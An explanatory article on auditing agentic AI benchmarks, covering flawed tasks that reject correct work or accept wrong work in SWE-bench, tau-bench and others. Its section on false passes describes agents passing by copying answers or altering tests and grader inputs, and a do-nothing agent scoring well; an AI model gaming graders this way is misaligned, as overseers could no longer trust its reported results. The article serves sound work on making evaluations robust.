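# Quality assurance of agentic benchmark tasks, graders and environments, and how well AI systems can do it

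## What an agentic benchmark task consists of, and how its grade can be wrong

An agentic benchmark is a set of tasks that an AI system carries out over many steps in a computer environment, such as repairing a program, analysing a dataset or changing a customer's flight booking. An automatic check then decides whether the system succeeded. The system is usually a language model plus software that lets the model run commands and read the results, a combination commonly called an agent. Developers quote scores on these benchmarks when they release a model, and practitioners use the scores to choose a model, as *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) notes about the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro.

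All of this depends on the automatic check being right, which is harder to ensure for an agent than for a multiple-choice exam. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. Agents need an elaborate set-up, with tools and an environment, and their outcomes, such as edited files or free text, have no fixed form. In *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, a talk on the same work, Kang calls the result "a large surface of unreliability".

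### The four parts of a task

One small task in SWE-Bench Pro concerns *vuls*, an open-source scanner that looks for known security holes in installed software. The agent has to make the scanner list the applications on a Mac.

The *instruction* is the text that tells the agent what to do. In SWE-Bench Pro it contains a problem statement, a list of requirements and, where relevant, the names of the functions and classes that the tests will call. The *environment* is a container (a packaged, reproducible computer system) that holds the vuls code as it was before the feature existed. The *reference solution* is the change that the project's own developers made. For code tasks people often call it the gold patch, because a patch is a file that lists edits to code. The *grader* consists of tests that the agent does not see, a list of those that must pass, and a script that runs them and reads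 the output. Some of the listed tests fail on the old code and pass once the feature works (fail-to-pass tests). Others pass both before and after, and check that the agent hasn't broken anything else.

The reference solution affects the grade by determining which tests count, even though the grader never compares the agent's code with it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) established this approach in *SWE-bench*. They ran each project's tests before and after the developers' change and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. The grader therefore includes a test because the developers' solution passes it, whether or not the instruction mentions the behaviour being tested.

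In the vuls task, the instruction left out a rule that a hidden test enforced. The test supplies an application at /System/Applications/Sample.app whose name fields are unreadable, so the scanner needs a substitute name. The reference solution uses the folder's name without the ".app" ending, and the test passes only if the answer is "Sample". The instruction required names exactly as returned, with only whitespace trimmed. Some agents answered "Sample.app", others kept the text of the error message, and none passed.

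Each part of this task looks fine by itself, since the instruction is readable, the code builds, the reference solution works, and the test matches what the reference solution does. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives two similar cases from ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific data-analysis tasks. In one, the instruction names the file ecg_1000hz.csv, but the reference solution reads bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv. In the other, the agent must save a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a string of characters, but the grading script searches the list for ordinary drug names such as Foscarnet. A reviewer can see either contradiction only by comparing two files.

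### When a task is valid

Dan and colleagues call a task valid if its grader accepts every solution that satisfies the instruction and rejects all others. A false fail is correct work that the grader rejects, and a false pass is wrong or missing work that it accepts. A single task can have both.

The vuls task produced false fails, but a task on *flipt*, another project in SWE-Bench Pro, allowed false passes. In the flipt task, the agent adds a cache, which stores recent results so that the program doesn't have to look them up again. The graded tests check only what happens when something goes wrong. Dan and colleagues point out that a cache passes even if its write function stores nothing and its read function always reports finding nothing.

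Such a task can be repaired by rewriting either the instruction or the tests so that the two agree. Dan and colleagues rewrote instructions and, with one small exception, left the tests unchanged, reasoning that weakening a test to fit an instruction changes what the benchmark measures. For the vuls task, they added to the instruction that the substitute name drops its .app ending and that unreadable fields stay empty. All five systems they then ran solved the task.

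The criterion covers every possible solution, and nobody can run them all. Applying it also requires judging what satisfies an instruction. For example, Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench on which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result, but the grader failed it. This was a false fail if using a loophole counts as following the policy, but the criterion doesn't determine whether it does.

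Zhu and colleagues use slightly different categories. Their outcome validity, which means that a positive grade and real success coincide, is close to *S* = *P*. They add task validity, which means that an agent should be able to succeed if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. In their example, a customer asks to change a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to look up the rules and refuse, which leaves the booking database unchanged. An agent that returns nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes without having read the rules.

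### The benchmarks

SWE-bench contains 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub. Its instructions are issues, which are bug reports and feature requests that people filed with the projects without intending them as exam questions. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) reports that OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to address overly specific tests, vague descriptions and complicated environments. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that human annotators had screened.

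The company Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro as a harder benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, with reference solutions that average 107 lines across four files. Of these tasks, 731 are public. Dan and colleagues revised the public tasks to make SWE-Bench Pro V2, which keeps 642 of them.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer service agents on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer, and a written policy limits what the agent may do. The grader compares the final database with the one outcome marked as correct, then checks the agent's messages for required facts. Yao, Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that a pass may be necessary but not sufficient for success, because an agent could pass after processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which violates the policy. *τ²-Bench*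 (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom domain in which the simulated customer also acts, for instance by switching off airplane mode on a mock phone. The grader in that domain checks conditions on the final state, such as whether the phone has service.

Terminal-Bench has 89 hand-made tasks at the command line, from compiling code to training models. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists each task's components as an instruction, a container, a test suite and an "oracle solution", another name for the reference solution.

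*ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 102 tasks drawn from 44 peer-reviewed papers in four disciplines. The agent writes a Python program, and a script checks the program's output against a criterion such as a minimum score on test data.

BIXBench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, consists of questions that an agent can answer only by analysing biological data. A chat model drafted the questions from finished analyses, and human analysts approved, edited or rejected them. FutureHouse counted 296 questions at launch, but the *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) gives 205, from 61 analysis scenarios. Domain experts later reviewed fifty of the questions again, and these make up BIXBench Verified-50.

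### Hard tasks, chance and contamination

A low pass rate does not show that a task is flawed, because agents can also score zero on a valid task that is too hard for them. A better agent would pass the valid task, but it would still fail the original vuls task unless it guessed the missing requirement. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking at which tasks agents pass and fail. If agents keep failing a task that seems easy, the task may be impossible, and if they pass only the difficult tasks, there may be a shortcut.

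On BIXBench, it is hard to separate agents' failures from the benchmark's faults. *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50* reports that frontier agents scored about 17–21% in the original study, and that modern agents did much better after reviewers removed or revised ambiguous items. Because both the agents and the questions changed, the rise does not measure how much of the early failure was the benchmark's fault. SWE-Bench Pro V2 has a similar problem. Its Hard split consists of 51 tasks on which at least two of five model families failed, and Dan and colleagues edited the instructions for 39 of them after selecting the tasks. Selecting tasks that models often fail seems to favor tasks with unclear instructions, although the number of edits may partly reflect the extra round of attention experts gave these tasks. Agents solved each task in at least one run,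 which is decent evidence that the tasks are possible.

Chance is another source of failures. The same agent can pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, because language models sample their output at random. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent runs of a task. For an agent that succeeded in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate is

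$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

where the expectation is the average over tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, and about 25% eight times out of eight. Had every task carried the same 61% chance, eight successes in a row would have happened about 2% of the time, so the tasks must differ a great deal, with some that the model nearly always solves and others that it rarely does.

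One failed run is therefore weak evidence about a task. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds (the software around the model) on all 642 tasks, and found that the task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. They attributed the remaining 65% to variation between runs. But they counted only one attempt per task with each combination of model and scaffold, so the 65% also includes differences in how well particular tasks suit particular models.

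Some variation in results that looks like chance comes from a flaw in the task or its tests. If the script for tau-bench's simulated customer leaves out the preferred payment method, the customer may answer differently in each run, which changes the final database. Yao and colleagues looked for such gaps by running each retail task more than 40 times and inspecting every task with a zero or low success rate. A test can also give different grades to identical code. Deng and colleagues ran each reference solution against the tests several times and dropped any task where it did not pass consistently.

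Contamination means that the model saw the answer in training. Deng and colleagues consider this a serious risk for any benchmark made from public code, because developers are likely to train models on openly licensed projects. They chose public projects with restrictive "copyleft" licences, hoping developers would avoid training on them, and bought private code from start-ups. Chen and colleagues removed five random data points from each test set where they could, so that a program recited from memory would produce the wrong output. Jimenez and colleagues compared solve rates on issues from before and after 2023 and found little difference for most models, but Claude 2 solved under 5% in both periods, which left little room for a difference to appear.

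A contaminated pass is not necessarily a false pass, because the code may work perfectly. The mistake is to treat the pass as a sign of ability. Looking up the answer during the run is a separate problem. A benchmark's operators can prevent it by closing the network, but they can't remove what a model has memorised at that stage. Contamination can also hide flaws in a task. A model that remembered the vuls developers' change would answer "Sample" and pass, and the missing requirement would go unnoticed.

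### Why authors miss their own flaws

The people who wrote these benchmarks were careful. For ScienceAgentBench, nine subject experts reviewed every task, and their comments led to revisions of 41 instructions. Annotators then checked tasks they had not written and refined 29 more. The file mismatch and the SMILES mismatch remained after both reviews.

Tu and colleagues explain such cases with two ideas from psychology. Solution fixation is the tendency to stay anchored to a solution one already has, and the curse of knowledge is the difficulty of imagining not knowing something one knows. An author who has written or studied a working solution has made dozens of small choices about file names, formats, rounding or what to do with a missing value. These choices come to seem too obvious to mention, so the author leaves them out of the instruction. Tu and colleagues did not test this interpretation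 by experiment, but it fits how the reviews worked. The experts on ScienceAgentBench had the reference program in front of them while they judged the instruction, so they could fill any gap without noticing it. The annotators ran the reference program to reproduce its results, but this would not reveal that an instruction named the wrong file, because the program opens the file specified in its own code.

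Deng and colleagues added the interface section to SWE-Bench Pro because they knew that valid solutions often fail by using a different function name from the one in the tests. But the people who wrote the requirements worked from the reference solution and the tests, and a missing .app ending is easy to overlook for someone who already knows the answer. Dan and colleagues therefore had each edited instruction tried out by an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution.

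People now ask AI systems to do the checking because it requires comparing the four parts of each task across hundreds of tasks, and expert time is scarce. On SWE-Bench Pro, 23 engineers needed 404 hours even with AI audits to show them where to look. Tu and colleagues had five models audit 50 bioinformatics tasks for under $15 and left experts to judge what the models reported.

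## Tasks that reject correct work

False fails have several possible causes:

- The instruction leaves out something that the grader requires and that a competent reader could not infer. The missing rule about ".app" in the vuls task was of this kind.
- The instruction contradicts the grader, so an agent fails by following it.
- The tests accept only one implementation, and reject code that behaves the same way but has a different internal structure.
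- The tests cover features that nobody requested.
- The reference answer is wrong, so a correct answer does not match it.
- The environment lacks something that the task needs, such as a program or a file.

SWE-bench offers some of the best-documented examples, because OpenAI has organised two large human reviews of its tasks.

### The 2024 screening

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track its models' ability to work autonomously, which it treated as a possible source of catastrophic risk. Impossible tasks would make the models look less capable than they were.

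OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a nearly impossible task, number 14520, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A user reports that a function accepts a "copy" setting but ignores it, and asks whether he is missing something. The project's developers decided to phase the setting out, so the hidden test requires the code to issue a deprecation warning that matches wording they settled on in a discussion the agent cannot see. An agent that made the setting work, which is a natural response to the report, would fail.

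OpenAI asked 93 Python developers to review a random 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks. Its engineers had labelled 50 tasks beforehand and used them to test applicants. Three developers then reviewed each task separately. They rated the clarity of the issue and the fairness of the tests on a scale from 0 to 3, where 2 or 3 meant a severe problem. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a severe rating or reported another major problem.

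The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% in total. The first two figures add up to 99.4%, so at least 31% of the tasks must have had both problems. OpenAI selected 500 of the roughly 540 tasks that remained, keeping as many of the most time-consuming ones as it could and drawing the rest at random.

Some of the discarded tasks were probably fine. OpenAI calls the filter "likely to be overzealous", and the reviewers often disagreed with each other. In *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) measured the reviewers' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.41 for the tests and less than 0.25 for the clarity of the issues, while the usual minimum for trusting such labels is about 0.67. The team then tried the same procedure on a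 similar dataset. Seven researchers spent about 882 hours on 840 tasks and met weekly to settle disagreements, but they never reached the minimum either. The 68.3% is therefore best read as the share of tasks to which at least one of three reviewers objected, and the share that was actually broken could be much lower.

### The February 2026 audit

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. To find out whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, OpenAI reviewed the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any flaw that any of them reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had flaws in the tests or the description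 that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

OpenAI divided the flaws into two main groups. Narrow tests, which enforce details of one implementation, affected 49 of the 138 tasks (35.5%). Wide tests, which check for functionality that the task description doesn't mention, affected 26 (18.8%). Another 7 (5.1%) had miscellaneous problems.

The example of a narrow test is pylint-4551. Pylint checks Python code and includes a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a project's classes. According to the issue, pyreverse doesn't read type hints, which are notes in the code that give each variable's type. The issue includes a short class with a parameter "a" whose hint marks it as text, and the requested diagram lists the type next to the name.

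The developers' solution happened to include a new helper function called get_annotation, which the test file imports by name at the top. If the function does not exist, Python stops with an import error before it runs any tests in the file. An agent can therefore make pyreverse draw the right diagram and still fail because it gave its helper another name or didn't write a separate helper.

In sympy-18199, the tests are too wide. Sympy is a library for symbolic mathematics, and its function nthroot_mod finds whole numbers *x* that solve

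$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p$$

which means that $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. If $a$ is a multiple of $p$, then $x = 0$ is always a solution, but the function failed to return it. The issue describes this and gives an example with $a = 17^2$, $n = 5$ and $p = 17$.

The developers fixed this bug together with two others in a single change, which also made the function work when $p$ is not a prime number. SWE-bench took the instruction from one of the three issues but the tests from the whole change. OpenAI found that models often fixed the missing root correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

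These cases differ in whether the rejected solution lacks any behaviour. The rejected pylint solution does everything that a pyreverse user would notice, so the obvious repair for pylint-4551 is a test that checks the diagram. The rejected sympy solution does lack some behaviour, but only behaviour that the instruction doesn't mention, so one could repair sympy-18199 by either removing the extra tests or adding the other two issues to the instruction.

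The sympy flaw can be classed as a fault in the tests or in the instruction, because changing either one would fix it. OpenAI has classed such flaws both ways. Its later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, renamed wide tests "underspecified prompts". Tu and colleagues instruct their AI auditor to attribute a flaw to the instruction whenever it could lie in either the instruction or the reference solution. Counts of flaws by cause partly depend on such conventions, so they are hard to compare between audits.

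### How much of SWE-bench Verified is flawed

The figure of 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. A news report, The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, applied it to the whole benchmark, which would be 297 tasks. But OpenAI had selected tasks that o3 struggled with, and these are likely to have more flaws that block correct work than tasks that o3 solved every time.

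The audit does give a minimum for the whole benchmark. 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, and 82 out of 500 is 16.4%. If a share *f* of the other 362 tasks is also flawed, the total share is

$$\frac{82 + 362f}{500}$$

This is 16.4% if *f* is zero, and 20% if *f* is 5%. *f* is unlikely to be zero. A model can get past an unstated requirement by guessing it or remembering the project's code, which makes the task look sound. Tasks with tests that are too weak would also mostly end up among the 362, because agents tend to pass them.

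The minimum holds only if the reviewers were right about the 82 tasks, and an earlier estimate was much lower. It comes from *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report by Brand and Denain (2025) for the research organisation Epoch AI. They started with 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, examined 40 by hand and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark, and including tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved raised it to 10%. They concluded that between 5% and 10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed.

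The two estimates differ partly because OpenAI looked at more tasks. But OpenAI also found a higher share of flaws among the tasks it looked at, which is surprising, since Brand and Denain chose tasks that had defeated every system and judged them strictly on purpose. Chance alone doesn't explain it either. With 40 tasks, the 35% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, which still leaves it short of 59.4%. I suspect the number of reviewers matters most here

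OpenAI had at least six engineers look at each task, and each additional reviewer might notice a flaw or object to something harmless. OpenAI's second team should have removed some of the harmless objections, but it faced the same unclear standard as everyone else.

### Contradictions, wrong answers and missing software

When an instruction contradicts the grader, careful agents do worst, and the task can produce both false fails and false passes. In the ScienceAgentBench task where the instruction specifies SMILES strings but the grader checks for drug names, an agent that follows the instruction cannot match the names, but one that ignores it and writes plain names can.

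In the task whose instruction names the wrong data file, the fault is in the instruction, not the grading script. The script compares the agent's output with the reference solution's output, so an agent can analyse the named file without mistakes and still fail because it used the wrong data. Correcting the file name in the instruction would fix the task.

These are two of twelve flaws that Tu and colleagues reported and the benchmark's creators confirmed. Tu and colleagues place seven in the instruction, four in the reference solution and one, the SMILES mismatch, in the grading script. Some are as small as a singular name where the grader expects a plural, or a wrong path for the output file.

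The flaws in reference solutions include a wrong deforestation rate and a mix-up between two statistics, Pearson's *r* and R². BIXBench had a similar error. Its reference analysis counted FAM138A as a protein-coding gene, but the gene produces a long non-coding RNA, which cells do not translate into protein. Rewriting the instruction can't fix an error like this. Someone who knows the subject well enough has to notice that the answer is wrong.

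It can be unclear whether a reference answer is wrong or the instruction is incomplete. Another BIXBench question asks about "all significantly differentially expressed genes", meaning genes whose activity differs between groups of samples. The reference program first drops two samples, KL3 and WL3, which the question doesn't mention. If the author had a good scientific reason to drop them, as Tu and colleagues think likely, the instruction should have included this step. If not, the reference answer is wrong. Either way, an agent that uses all the samples may fail.

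Missing software can make a task impossible even when the instruction, tests and reference answer agree. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to inspect a project's history with git, in a container that has neither git nor the history. The grader can also lack software it needs. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, a test needs the program SoftHSM, which the container doesn't include, so the test never runs and the grader counts it as a failure.

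Whether a task rejects correct work can depend on whose computers run it. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team moved the evaluation into standard containers in 2024 to make it more reliable. Even so, Epoch AI runs only the 484 of 500 tasks that were validated on its own infrastructure, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### When a grader may require something unstated

Every instruction leaves something out, but it is underspecified only if a competent reader could not infer what is missing. People disagree about how much inference it is fair to expect.

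The main argument for letting tasks leave some requirements unstated is that programmers infer requirements all the time. A bug report usually describes one symptom, and the person who fixes it has to read the surrounding code, follow the project's conventions and deal with the cause. An agent that can't do this is less useful, so a benchmark should be able to measure this ability. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* explicitly makes inference part of the job.

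The prompt in this 2026 benchmark tells the agent that there is no user to answer questions and that it should "resolve ambiguity with reasonable engineering judgment".

Spelling everything out can also give away the solution. Dan and colleagues found an instruction in SWE-Bench Pro that told the agent which block of code to edit. And if reviewers remove every issue that needs interpretation, the remaining ones are unusually clear. Brand and Denain point out that this is why SWE-bench Verified leaves out much of the messiness of ordinary programming.

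Brand and Denain also describe a task where there is a strong case for expecting the solver to infer an unstated requirement. The issue is about a failure with negative hours, but the tests also check negative minutes. They counted the task as flawed because they wanted an upper bound on the error rate. But a developer who fixed the hours and left the minutes broken would have done a poor job, so it seems fair to test for both.

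The main argument against relying on inference is that readers differ in what they can infer. When Oliva and colleagues labelled tasks, they agreed most about the tests in a week with many tasks from a project they had already discussed at length, and least in a week with a project whose subject they didn't know well. Reviewers who have seen the reference solution also tend to overestimate what others can infer, an effect known as the curse of knowledge.

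A model's success at meeting an unstated requirement doesn't show that the task is fair, because the model may have remembered the requirement. In task 14725 from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning includes a note that the parameter may have appeared around Django 4.1 or 4.2. The task was one of 31 solved by GPT-5.2 that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. A grader that relies on unstated details can thus favour a model that has memorised the project over one that reasons better.

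The rubric for the 2024 screening contains both views. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* let reviewers accept an issue with "some blanks to fill in" if it had a sensible interpretation, but also said that tests must not rely on any details missing from the issue. Taken literally, the second rule would exclude any test that checks how the agent filled in a blank. Reviewers had to find their own compromise, which may be one reason they agreed so little. The rubric specifically warns about tests that rely on a new function name, yet pylint-4551 passed the screening, so none of its three reviewers can have rated the problem as severe.

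Later benchmarks differ on how much the instruction must state. Dan and colleagues require it to state every behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how to implement it. This rule is easy to apply, but it would require the instruction in the negative-hours task to mention minutes, which would make the task easier and perhaps less realistic.

*Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks that involve different languages and regions, lets tasks leave more unstated. An agent must be able to infer each tested behaviour from the instruction, the data or common knowledge in the region concerned. But the instruction must state anything that isn't part of the challenge, such as the output format. German sales tax law has too many exceptions for any general rule to cover, so the instruction for a task on it names a particular version of the law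 and a list of products. Apparently, a task may leave something unstated when working it out is the skill under test.

Tu and colleagues ask instead whether the agent could discover the missing detail. Their auditor ignores missing file names and column names, which an agent can find by looking at the data, but reports missing choices of method, such as a threshold or a variable to adjust for. In one BIXBench question, the reference program compares patients with and without a disease and adjusts for sex, but the instruction doesn't mention the adjustment. An agent may find a column for sex in the data, but it can't infer from this that the reference program adjusts for sex, and an analysis without the adjustment may be just as defensible.

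This suggests a stricter test. The code or data should not only allow a competent reader to arrive at the required answer, but also give that reader a reason to reject the alternatives that the grader rejects. The negative-minutes requirement passes this test because leaving the minutes broken is hard to defend, but the name get_annotation fails it, since any other name would work as well. The scikit-learn task passes only in part. An experienced developer might infer that an unused setting calls for a deprecation warning, but could not infer the sentence that the warning has to contain.

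Another option is to let the agent ask questions. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a language model plays a user who knows the goal but not the hidden tests. If the agent asks about a detail the user doesn't care about, such as the name of an internal helper function, the user replies that the agent can decide. This reduces guesswork, but the tests then have to accept whatever the agent chooses. A test like the one in pylint-4551 would still reject an agent that had asked about the name and been told to choose its own.

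## Tasks that can be passed without doing the work

When a strong system keeps failing a task, its developers have a reason to inspect the task. A false pass looks like success, so fewer people investigate it. OpenAI's 2026 audit, for example, covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with.

Some false passes happen because the tests check too little, so an agent can pass with work that is incomplete or wrong. The flipt tests, for example, would accept a cache that stores nothing. An agent can also pass by doing nothing if the correct outcome is identical to the starting state. In other tasks the agent can find the answer, perhaps in a file or in the project's history, and submit a correct result that it copied. Finally, an agent may be able to influence the grader, for instance by altering the tests or the results that the grader reads. Adding tests helps only where the existing ones check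 too little. Preventing copying and tampering requires a barrier between the agent and the grading materials.

### Weak tests in SWE-bench Verified

The 2024 screening of SWE-bench aimed to remove unclear issues and unfair tests, so weak tests could remain. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for weak tests by having GPT-4o write additional ones. The model read the issue and the existing tests, chose where in the code a new test belonged, and wrote up to 61 versions. The researchers then ran the new tests on the reference solution and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. If a patch behaved differently from the reference solution, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the original tests were too weak. Writing the tests cost about $1.60 per task.

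One of the tasks they caught comes from seaborn, a statistical charting library. Its function PolyFit fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values, and the issue asks for it to handle missing values. The original test removes *x* and *y* from the same rows. An agent built by IBM wrote a patch that drops missing *x* values and missing *y* values separately, then raises an error if the two lists have different lengths. The lengths always match in the original test, so the patch passed. It failed a new test in which only *x* had missing values.

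Yu and colleagues found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks (5.2%). Agents on the public leaderboard had submitted 584 passing patches for these tasks, and 92 of the patches (15.7%) were wrong. They also repaired the program that reads the test logs, which sometimes mistook a stray message for a test name when an entry ran over two lines. The program had produced wrong lists of tests for 271 tasks, and correcting the lists exposed 79 patches that had wrongly passed. Two patches were in both groups, so 169 patches had wrongly passed in total.

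That averages just under four patches for each of the 45 agents, or less than one percentage point of the score. The correction still changed 11 of the 45 rankings because some agents had such close scores. Amazon's agent had led with 55.0%, against 54.2% for an agent called devlo, and after the correction both had 53.6%.

The true number of tasks with weak tests is probably higher than 26. The method compares passing patches with the reference solution, so it could not examine the 18% of tasks that no agent had solved. It also relied on GPT-4o, which is weak by current standards. But the method assumes the reference solution is correct, and a new test can require behavior on which reasonable solutions differ. Only the two reviewers could catch new tests that fail correct patches, and reviewers of SWE-bench tasks have often disagreed about what a fair test is.

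### Patches that pass the tests but that maintainers reject

Tests can also miss things that matter to a project's maintainers. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 AI-written patches. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch into the project, and METR did not tell them where the patches came from.

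The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human-written reference solutions, all of which the projects had accepted years before or at least some time ago. They would have merged only 68% of them. METR used this figure as a baseline and divided the acceptance rate for AI patches by it:

$$\text{adjusted acceptance} = \frac{\text{share of attempts that maintainers would merge}}{0.68}$$

A model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 percentage points below the pass rate from the tests, and the raw rate was 34.9 points below it.

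The size of the adjusted gap is uncertain because the 68% baseline comes from only 47 human patches. Its margin of error is about 13 points either way, which METR's error estimates don't include. The two gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and the maintainers would have merged about 23%. If the true baseline were 55%, the adjusted gap would shrink to about 16 points, which is still substantial, and if it were 81%, the gap would grow to about 30. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would have made the baseline too high and the gap too large.

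Whether this gap is a flaw in the grader depends on why the maintainers rejected a patch. They could say that it didn't solve the issue or had bugs, that it broke other code, or that its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. If a patch has a bug or breaks other code, some input should make the program misbehave, and someone could write a test for it, so passing the patch is a false pass. But the instruction didn't ask the agent to follow the project's conventions, and ordinary tests can't measure readability. By the criterion that Dan and colleagues use, the grader is right to accept a working patch that is badly written.

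METR found rejections of all these kinds, and the mix varied by model. More of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but maintainers also found more functional failures among those that passed. The main change with Claude Opus 4 was that fewer patches failed the tests and more had quality as their only problem. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models on quality.

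Better tests would probably close only part of the gap. The corrections in UTBoost overturned 7 of the 275 passes by Amazon's agent and 3 of the 271 by devlo, or 1–3%, while METR's maintainers rejected roughly 40% of passing patches, even after the adjustment. The agents were different, and UTBoost could catch only the errors that GPT-4o's tests covered, but the difference is so large that many of the maintainers' objections must concern things that such tests don't check. Some of those objections were substantial, since the unadjusted gap fell only from 34.9 points to 23.8 when METR counted every patch that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to being merged.

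METR does not conclude that agents can't write acceptable patches, because the agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and better prompting might resolve many of the complaints. The result matters more for people who use benchmark scores to predict how useful agents will be. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human about 50 minutes if the tests determine success, and on tasks that take 8 minutes if the maintainers do. It warns that SWE-bench's range of task lengths is too narrow for stable estimates.

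### An agent that does nothing

Graders that reward inaction are easier to expose, because anyone can submit an empty response and check the score. Zhu and colleagues did this with tau-bench. An agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks, because in that share of tasks the agent should refuse the request and leave the database unchanged, as with the non-refundable ticket. An agent based on GPT-4o scored lower on the airline tasks, at 35%. A third agent, which answered every request by printing the whole database, scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks, because some tasks only require certain text to appear in the reply.

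An agent that does nothing compares even better on pass^k, which measures reliability over repeated runs. On the benchmark's GitHub page, Yao and colleagues list an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that passes 46% of airline tasks in a single run but only 22.5% in all four of four runs. The agent that does nothing scores 38% for any number of runs.

On *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard run by a team at Princeton University, 13 of the 26 entries, including one for GPT-5, score below the 38% that an empty program would get. These agents aren't less useful than an empty program. They presumably completed some bookings but failed some of the refusal tasks by making a change that the policy forbids. The refusal tasks do catch agents that give in to customers, but a reader will naturally compare a score of 36% with zero rather than with the 38% that requires no ability.

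Tau-bench's makers have repaired many of its tasks since then, but it is unclear whether they have fixed this flaw. They tell users to switch to τ²-bench, which includes fixes to the code. Barres dates a further release, τ³-bench, to March 2026, and Barres and colleagues write that it includes "a broad set of community-driven fixes" to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. In *τ-bench (airline, original)*, the Princeton team counts 24 of the 50 airline tasks as faulty, and it offers the other 26 as a separate benchmark, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The faults include ambiguous instructions, dates in the past, and answer keys that contradict the policy.

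Repairing an answer key can make the empty-response problem worse. Some of the faulty keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling. In the corrected task, the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. Unless the grader also checks what the agent looked up or told the customer, the correction adds another task that an empty response can pass. Running the do-nothing agent on the repaired tasks would be an easy way to check for this.

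### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues examined tau-bench while developing a checklist for people who build or use agentic benchmarks. They collected the benchmarks that eight AI companies had cited in model releases between January 2024 and March 2025, added some that had won academic awards, and narrowed the resulting 78 to 17 agentic ones. They based the checklist on the good practices and known faults of these benchmarks, advice from software testing, and their own experience building benchmarks.

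The checklist's ten items on task validity cover the tools, the environment and the set-up. Authors using it check, for example, whether the instruction gives the tool versions, whether every task starts from a clean environment, whether the agent can access the reference answers, and whether an automatic solver can complete the tasks. They also look into odd results in trial runs.

The checklist's items on outcome validity depend on how the benchmark grades. A grader that searches a reply for the right phrase should not accept the phrase with "not" in front of it, or a list of every possible answer. One that compares final states should allow for every correct outcome and detect unwanted side effects. Tests of code should have human review and an objective measure of quality, such as the share of the code that the tests run. If a language model does the grading, the benchmark's developers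 should show how well its grades match people's.

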